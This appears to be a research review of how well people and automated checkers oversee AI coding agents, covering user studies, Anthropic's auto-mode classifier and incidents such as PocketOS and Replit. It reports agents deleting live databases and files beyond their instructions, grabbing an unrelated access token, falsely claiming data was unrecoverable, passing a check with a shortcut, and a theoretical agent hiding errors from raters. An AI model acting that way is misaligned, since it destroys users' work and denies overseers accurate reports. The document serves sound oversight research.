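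Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in an official report. The board could not subpoena records about the Royal Majesty or question witnesses under its own authority, so it relied on what a Coast Guard inquiry collected. The chief officer testified that at 5 and 6 p.m. the GPS and land-based positions had been within about a mile of each other, although the ship must already have been many miles off course. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

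A bigger problem is that these investigations started with a disaster, so they contain little about the times when the same design did no harm. Power Peg sat unused on Knight's servers for nine years. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving fleet, another vehicle had hit Uber's car. The account of a fatal trip could be the same whether the design flaw led to a death once in 500 trips or once in 50,000. Reports of AI agents deleting files and databases have the same gap. They can establish that such a failure is possible and explain how it happened, but they can't show how often it happens or whether another design would have done better.

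These three accidents are evidence about interfaces, habits and the companies that shaped both. Each machine was following rules that people had written, so the accidents provide no evidence about agents that learn to hide problems.

Uber could have collected some of the missing figures itself by using the cameras facing its operators to count how often they looked away on trips that ended safely. It rarely checked the recordings, but still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018.

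## Controlled studies of people supervising AI agents

It is harder to count how often users of AI agents miss a dangerous request than how often drivers look away from the road, because such requests are rare and missed ones often go unrecorded. Researchers therefore create dangerous requests themselves and record which participants catch them.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it had hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved the command.

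Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

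Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, so adding a person to the classifier raises the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, where their help would have been most useful. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. The missed commands may have looked less dangerous to both the testers and the classifier.

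Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop could reflect approval fatigue, or the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of dangerous commands.

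The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have read less carefully than the owner of a shop's database would. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. A person who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored just as well. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. Still, to match the classifier, users would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often on their own projects as the testers did, which seems unlikely.

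### Why other studies report higher catch rates

People did much better in two smaller studies. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, and the volunteers refused 45% of these when shown an ordinary permission prompt.

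In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven actions.

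In both studies, participants only had to judge requests, and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers also had coding to do, and saw one dangerous command in a session that could run to dozens of prompts. Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation showed the same contrast. Ordinary use of an agent is closer to Anthropic's set-up, so the low figure is probably the better guide. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap arises because the danger is rare. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future experiments vary how often it appears.

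Approving an action in Yan's study was not always a lapse, either. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many users would welcome it, and 30 of the 34 people who reviewed each action individually let it go ahead.

### Faults that pass the tests

A user who skips the prompts can still check the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

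Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but much of what they did could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not have.

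Participants checked a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases. They produced evidence of the fault in 35 of these, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. Most of the failures therefore happened when people chose what to check, before they had any evidence to interpret.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. Their checks were better targeted and they more often recognised what they found, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed.

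A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but a single correct task afterwards may have been enough to make them relax again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

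### Understanding the code and learning to write it

Several other experiments test whether people understand what an agent has made, but not whether they notice faults in it. A user who doesn't understand the code is presumably less likely to notice them.

The evidence is weakest where researchers relied on people's own impressions. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI, compared two tools that 20 students used for 40 minutes each. GitHub Copilot suggested code and answered questions while the student did the rest. OpenHands, an agent, edited files and ran programs by itself. Students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. But 55% reported understanding Copilot's output better, a result that fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). One student had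 to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file.

In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) compared Copilot's question-answering mode with its newer agent mode among 24 developers. The agent cut the average time by 62% without a significant gain in correctness, and the developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, directly tested how well students understood their own code after building a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant with AI help. Half of the 54 computer science students used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets quoted in the questions.

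People who used the agent built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions about their code. They did worse when asked what the code contained and what parts of it were for, but not when asked what would happen if part of it were changed. This last type of question is arguably the closest to what an overseer needs, because it requires people to anticipate, which is the third of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

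The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this difference, those students did worse than the others.

A randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026 tested how well 52 mostly junior software engineers learned a programming library they had never used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the code for them, and half worked by hand. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic suspects that the engineers without AI learned to debug because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators. The trial involved no agent and nothing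 to supervise, so it bears only on whether people will have the skill to catch faults in future.

How people use an AI assistant may matter as much as whether they use one. In Anthropic's trial, four engineers who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

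In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern among 40 freelance developers. They estimated how much of the work each developer had handed to AI tools and tested how well the developer remembered the resulting program. The two measures were barely correlated (−0.145). The correlation reached −0.44 only when they excluded a cluster of about 30% of the developers, who had relied on AI fairly heavily and still remembered their programs well. The stronger figure is hard to trust because they chose whom to exclude after seeing the results.

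### Displays that show more of the agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users catch more of an agent's faults when a better display shows them what it has done. Its three studies, of 12 people each, used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype whose agent browses the web for the user. The interface lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

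In the first study, people used the prototype as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

Next, the researchers tried three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers used different tasks for each design, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes a process look reasonable even when one of its steps has gone wrong.

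In the third study, the team built the checklist into the full record of the agent's actions and compared it with the original display. Users judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new version and 35 with the old one. They also found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, although with so few people the difference could be chance. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new version and 3.6 with the old one.

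The checklist may have caused some of that misplaced confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so requirements that the agent mistakenly reported as met got a green tick.

Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their facts from a separate record of what the agent did. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, it asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing in the request looks wrong. The researchers tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 people using each.

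| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

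With the last version, people refused 37 more unsafe requests out of 120 than with the first, but only 7 more harmless ones, so they were telling the two apart better as well as refusing more. Most of the gain came from simply showing the facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, of which people approved 7 of 30 with either of the last two versions.

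These gains would take a lot of users' time and lead to many mistaken refusals if dangerous requests were rare. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, a user with the last version's rates would refuse about 142 harmless requests for every 1,000 and spend more than nine hours reading, with a 76% chance of catching the unsafe one. Prompts like this make sense for a few consequential actions, but not for every command.

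The software behind the display could also block actions by itself. In a scripted test with one agent and no person involved, blocking cut the number of runs in which an unsafe action went through from 52 of 120 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with blocking and 104 without it. This result, from researchers outside Anthropic, supports the company's finding that automatic checks can stop far more than a person does.

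*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people who watched agents use manipulative websites. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### Approving plans, rules and groups of changes

Another approach is to ask people for fewer, more consequential decisions, for example by having the agent present a plan before it starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they seem to read the plans.

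However, a plan can include only what the agent foresees. Users of Magentic-UI could edit its plan before it started, but the agent was already working when it failed to find the child's price and decided to guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. A user who has approved a good plan may therefore watch the agent less closely as it works.

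Users can also set rules in advance. Yan had one group of participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules then applied throughout the simulated day. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, around 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve or reject each action individually.

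Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, so careless rules don't explain the result. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% for people without rules. Approval fatigue doesn't explain this difference well, because the group with rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average compared with 18. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. The comparison calls for some caution because Yan recruited part of the rules group later, without random assignment.

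In a third group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. These users blocked 54% of the excessive actions, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no improvement either, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouped review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. They argue that people judge related changes better side by side, but they offer no trial as evidence. The closest evidence is indirect. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the seven agent users who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 66% for the 20 who clicked "Accept All". The seven also knew more about web programming beforehand, so how they accepted changes may not explain the gap. Participants in *Looks Fine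 to Me* reviewed each finished function as a whole and still missed most of the silent defects, though nobody tested whether smaller pieces would have helped.

### Making people stop and think

Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive proposals would deliberately slow the user down. They call this strategic friction, and it takes four forms:

- **Committing in advance.** Users record their own view before they see the agent's. The shop owner might write down that there should be about 300 test orders. A report of 412 deletions would then look wrong at once.
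- **Delay and choice.** Users decide when to see the AI's output, or whether to see it at all, so that they can still work unaided.
- **Questions at high-stakes moments.** Before a risky approval, the agent asks something like "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The shop owner might then realise that they were assuming the script pointed at the copy of the database.
- **Gates.** The agent can't take a consequential step until the user has explicitly verified it, and it may offer several options instead of a single recommendation.

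Some of this builds on *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing people to engage with a problem can reduce their overreliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that do this. The 2021 study also concerned people making decisions with AI advice, whereas an agent's user may face dozens of requests in a session. If a question appears before every approval, users could start clicking through it without thinking.

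The newer evidence supports some of the proposals more than others. Many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants checked the code without looking for specific problems, and a well-chosen question could help with that. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks. These could achieve little by themselves, judging by Anthropic's figures, because even testers early in a session caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Another proposal is that the person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. This would remove the user's conflict of interest but require a second person's time.

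One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act. *Looks Fine to Me* partly supports them, since people with more experience of agents were no better at finding silent defects. Another objection they answer is that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. The trials are split on this. The checklist in Magentic-UI raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy, but people refused more unsafe requests when Hossain and colleagues' prompts gave them more facts.

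Users may also resist added friction. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study recognised that they understood less of their code with the agent, but still preferred it. One student who had to use the chatbot called it "totally useless". Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about being able to undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. The paper recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions. Designers also cannot rely on users to identify which interface protects them. Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the one in which they blocked the fewest excessive actions.

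## Usage records and incidents from deployed agents

Companies that run agents can log every permission prompt and answer. Unlike paid testers, the people in these logs are working on their own projects and have something to lose. But the record looks the same whether someone read a command carefully or clicked without looking.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, although users still rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which lets the agent do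 almost anything because it can write its own programs.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Two users can have the same approval rate even if only one of them reads the prompts. If each answers 1,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, the first user might read them all and refuse the ten dangerous commands, plus 20 harmless ones because she would rather do the job another way. The second might refuse 30 at random without reading any. Both would have an approval rate of 97%, but the second would probably catch none of the dangerous commands. If fewer than 3% of requests deserve a refusal, a perfect overseer would approve more than 97% of requests.

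The contrast with plans is also ambiguous. It shows that users don't approve everything, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject it only because they want a different approach.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that users increasingly approve requests without checking them, or that better models make fewer bad requests. Changes in what triggers a permission prompt also affect the rate. In one update, Anthropic removed the prompts for certain read-only commands. Users presumably approved almost all of these, so removing them would by itself have lowered the rate.

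The bypass figures are clearer evidence, because people who have switched off the prompts cannot be reading them, though some may run the agent on an isolated machine where it can do little damage. The strongest evidence of inattention among people who still see the prompts is Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which testers blocked only 13.6% of the commands.

### Whether experienced users still watch

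Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs to study how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns.

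Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives this difference less weight, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

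The increase could have other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Turns without approvals may also last longer, giving users more time to interrupt even if they paid no more attention per minute.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

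Users interrupt agents for reasons besides correcting them. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about three turns out of 100. The logs don't record how many turns needed a correction, so it is unknown whether three is too few.

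At Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because they had less to fix.

Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves the user little time to lose track. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

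Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, so people seem to be less involved in the work that is hardest to check. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible.

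### Automated checking becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers who had not chosen a different one. Large companies and customers using the API still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

The model that checks the agent's actions receives the user's messages and the actions the agent is attempting. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from this model so that they can't lead it to approve something. Anthropic also hides the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of files the agent has read, because those could contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first pass clears most actions, and the model reasons at length only about the rest.

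In the March tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

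Such a miss could easily happen in the online shop described earlier, because the checker doesn't see the contents of the settings file. Like the owner, it would see a deletion that matches the request.

Anthropic's main evidence from real use is a comparison of manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions in May and June 2026, and they came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent had caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

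The difference is large, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm.

Differences in how often sessions are flagged could matter even more. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them with serious harm, so auto mode would look slightly worse. These flagging rates are invented. Anthropic didn't publish the real ones, which could just as well widen the gap in auto mode's favour.

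The new default may free people to concentrate on decisions they take seriously, such as approving plans. It also adds a check for many users, because auto mode ignores their rules that approve every Python program and reviews the commands of people who used to skip permission checks altogether. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

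The other reading is that auto mode removes the last routine occasion for a user to look at what the agent is doing. A user who approves a prompt without much thought may still notice from it that the agent has moved on to the database. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, but by then the agent may have worked alone for hours. Like Bainbridge's operator, the user then has to respond to an alarm without having followed the process.

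The evidence suggests that the checker is better than people at stopping individual dangerous commands, since people caught so few. No published study has measured what happens to users' awareness once the prompts disappear. It is also unclear whether users will spend the time they save on supervision. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more batches of code changes, which someone must review.

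### Fieldwork in a fly laboratory

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a team of biologists and computer scientists who test whether agents can do ordinary laboratory work. The team sets a task, runs the agent, then examines the results and records.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The proper method was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the problem only when it looked at how the agent had produced the number.

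An agent could also introduce an error when it moves data between programming languages. Python indexes from zero and MATLAB from one, so every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment of the fly's movement.

Ryo, the lead researcher, had a simple first check for data like these. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A one-frame shift would pass this check because the lines would still alternate. Passi and Singh conclude that agents should show people a few cues chosen for the task instead of everything they do. In an example they take from another study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about US presidents' birthplaces.

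Giving the agent more instructions beforehand helps only up to a point. The team argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt. If they included too little, the agent had to make its own assumptions, and if they included too much, the scientists had already done the important thinking for it. Users in general face a similar problem, because the more errors they try to prevent in advance, the less work the agent saves them.

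The fieldwork covers one laboratory and gives no failure rates. The laboratory's members were experts whose job was to look for mistakes, yet they nearly accepted the single-fly result. An ordinary user would probably have missed the problem. Because the team examined runs after they had finished, these cases are better evidence about reviewing results than about watching an agent live.

Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London, where some developers said they felt pushed out of programming as they watched tools produce code for hours or days. They also complained that recent versions of Claude Code no longer displayed the model's reasoning. Cat Wu, the product's head, told Bloomberg that the system was "incredibly secure". That doesn't really address their complaints, since a secure system can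 still be impossible to follow.

### Incidents and how well others have confirmed them

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped. In one, an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Most incidents outside the company become public through the person who suffered the loss, and often the only account of the cause is the agent's own. The table separates what the companies involved have confirmed from what they have not.

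| Incident | Main route | Confirmed by a company involved | Known only from the user or the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Speed | The deletion, the lack of an undo and the recovery | The agent's reasons, and what staff knew about the access token |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Speed | Nothing | Everything |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Hidden state | The deletion | The agent's false statement about recovery |
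| Claude Code display changes, 2026 | Hidden state | The changes and the reasons for them | The effect on users' ability to supervise |
| Claude Code's 60-second limit, July 2026 | Speed | The reversal | Most of the timeline |

### PocketOS and the missing undo

PocketOS lost its database in late April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task.

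The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the company had created the token to manage web addresses and had no idea it could delete live data. The host, Railway, largely supports this in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which says that the token had the widest access possible and that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

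Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when someone made them through its website. When a program such as an AI agent sent the same request directly, Railway carried it out immediately, with no way to undo it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for anyone to step in, so faster notice after the request would not have prevented it. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered requests from programs, PocketOS would have had two days to notice the deletion and cancel it. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

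The agent's search of unrelated files for an access token was an earlier sign that it had gone outside its task, and someone watching at that moment could have stopped it. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that did much the same after a login error, and the rules for Anthropic's checker require it to block such searches.

The loss turned out to be temporary, though an account written in the first two days would have made it look permanent. Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone, but *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company recovered its data two days later. According to Railway's blog, the request had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete.

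Mallett also reports that when Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it should have asked first. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, because a model can write a plausible apology whatever the cause. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### Deletions that took seconds and minutes

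In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the claim, but the developer has since removed the post, and no one has independently confirmed the deletion.

If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 468 files a second. An overseer who took 65 seconds to notice, understand and stop it, like the shop owner in the earlier example, would have lost about 30,000 files and saved about 18,000. Because the harm grew steadily, as it did with Knight Capital's trades, noticing sooner would have reduced the loss in proportion, but a backup would have helped far more.

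In some cases, the best chance to notice a destructive command is before it runs. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The command listed three folders to delete, followed by "~/", which stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone who saw the command could have foreseen the damage if they noticed those two characters and knew what they meant.

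More time doesn't necessarily help users intervene either. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google developer forum, Saw_Moe shared an agent's admission that it had deleted a project folder by mistake. According to the agent, the delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes. The command included an option that stops Windows from asking for confirmation. A user could easily stop a command in that time, but only if they knew it was deleting the wrong folder. It is unclear from the post when the files disappeared, and they may have been deleted in the first few seconds.

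### Replit and a false statement about recovery

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. According to Lemkin, the agent then told him that the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

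If Lemkin had believed the agent's incorrect claim that the data couldn't be recovered, he might have given up or started rebuilding the database by hand. He already knew the data was gone, so noticing the loss sooner would not have shown him that he could still recover it. The claim doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive him, since a model can also make a confident claim about a recovery system it hasn't checked. Either way, a user in this position needs to check the hosting service's own records or try the recovery, because asking the agent again may produce the same error.

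### Changes to what Claude Code shows

Claude Code stopped showing file names in February 2026. One developer told Boris Cherny that seeing them had often prompted the developer to interrupt and give the agent more context. Claude Code also stopped showing the model's thinking because, Cherny said, most people don't look at it. This change also makes the tool respond faster, because it no longer has to summarize the thinking. Anthropic says the summaries are off by default in interactive sessions, and users can turn them back on. Neither change affects what the agent does.

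Designers can reasonably base a comfortable default display on what most users look at, but this is a poor guide to what supervision requires, because a few attentive users may notice many of the problems. Losing the file names probably matters more than losing the agent's thinking, because the names record what the agent opened, while a summary of its reasoning can omit important details. In a case like PocketOS, the name of an unrelated file would have been one of the few signs that the agent had left its task.

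The largest change came in July 2026, when a new version of Claude Code stopped waiting for users to answer its questions. Asking questions is one of the main ways Claude Code involves its user, and Anthropic's study of autonomy found that it pauses to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, shows a message from one of his sessions in which the agent reported receiving no response after 60 seconds and continuing without one.

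Alders had Claude compile most of the history, and he advises readers to check anything they intend to rely on. According to that history, Anthropic released the change on 1 July without mentioning it in the release notes. A user complained within hours, and the complaint drew 143 comments. Another user found a setting that changed the time limit and shared it there. Anthropic reversed the default on 3 July and mentioned the reversal in that version's release notes.

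This was a clear opportunity for mode confusion. If a question went unanswered for a minute, the agent continued, but someone who had used the previous version would assume that it was still waiting, and might step away. Faster notice would have helped only if the user could see the question, understand it and answer within that minute, possibly while other agents were asking questions too.

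## Mathematical results on when hiding information pays

The false statement by Replit's agent doesn't show whether its training had rewarded such statements. Theorists instead specify what earns an agent a reward and what a person can see, then calculate whether the agent scores higher by showing its work or hiding it. Their answers are exact for small artificial tasks. Whether these answers apply to real agents depends on how closely real training and real users match the assumptions.

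### A failed installation that looks like a skipped one

In RLHF, raters compare pairs of runs, and the training procedure infers each run's value from their choices. The standard method assumes that the raters saw everything that happened in each run. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens when raters see only part of each run, such as a log file.

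In the main example, an agent has to install two pieces of software. The first, a driver for an Nvidia graphics card, always installs correctly. The second, CUDA, lets programs use the card for calculations, and its installation sometimes fails. The agent can install CUDA in the ordinary way, so that the log records either a success or an error. Or it can add a few characters to the command that discard any error messages, so that the log still records a success but not a failure.

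The driver is worth 1 point to the rater and CUDA another 10, while a failed installation subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts 1 point more, because people dislike having failures hidden from them. CUDA installs correctly half the time.

Suppose the log shows success for the driver and nothing for CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the driver, which is worth 1 point, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely will value the run at −2. If the log had shown the error, the rater would have valued the run at 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2 points, even though it lowers the run's actual value by 1.

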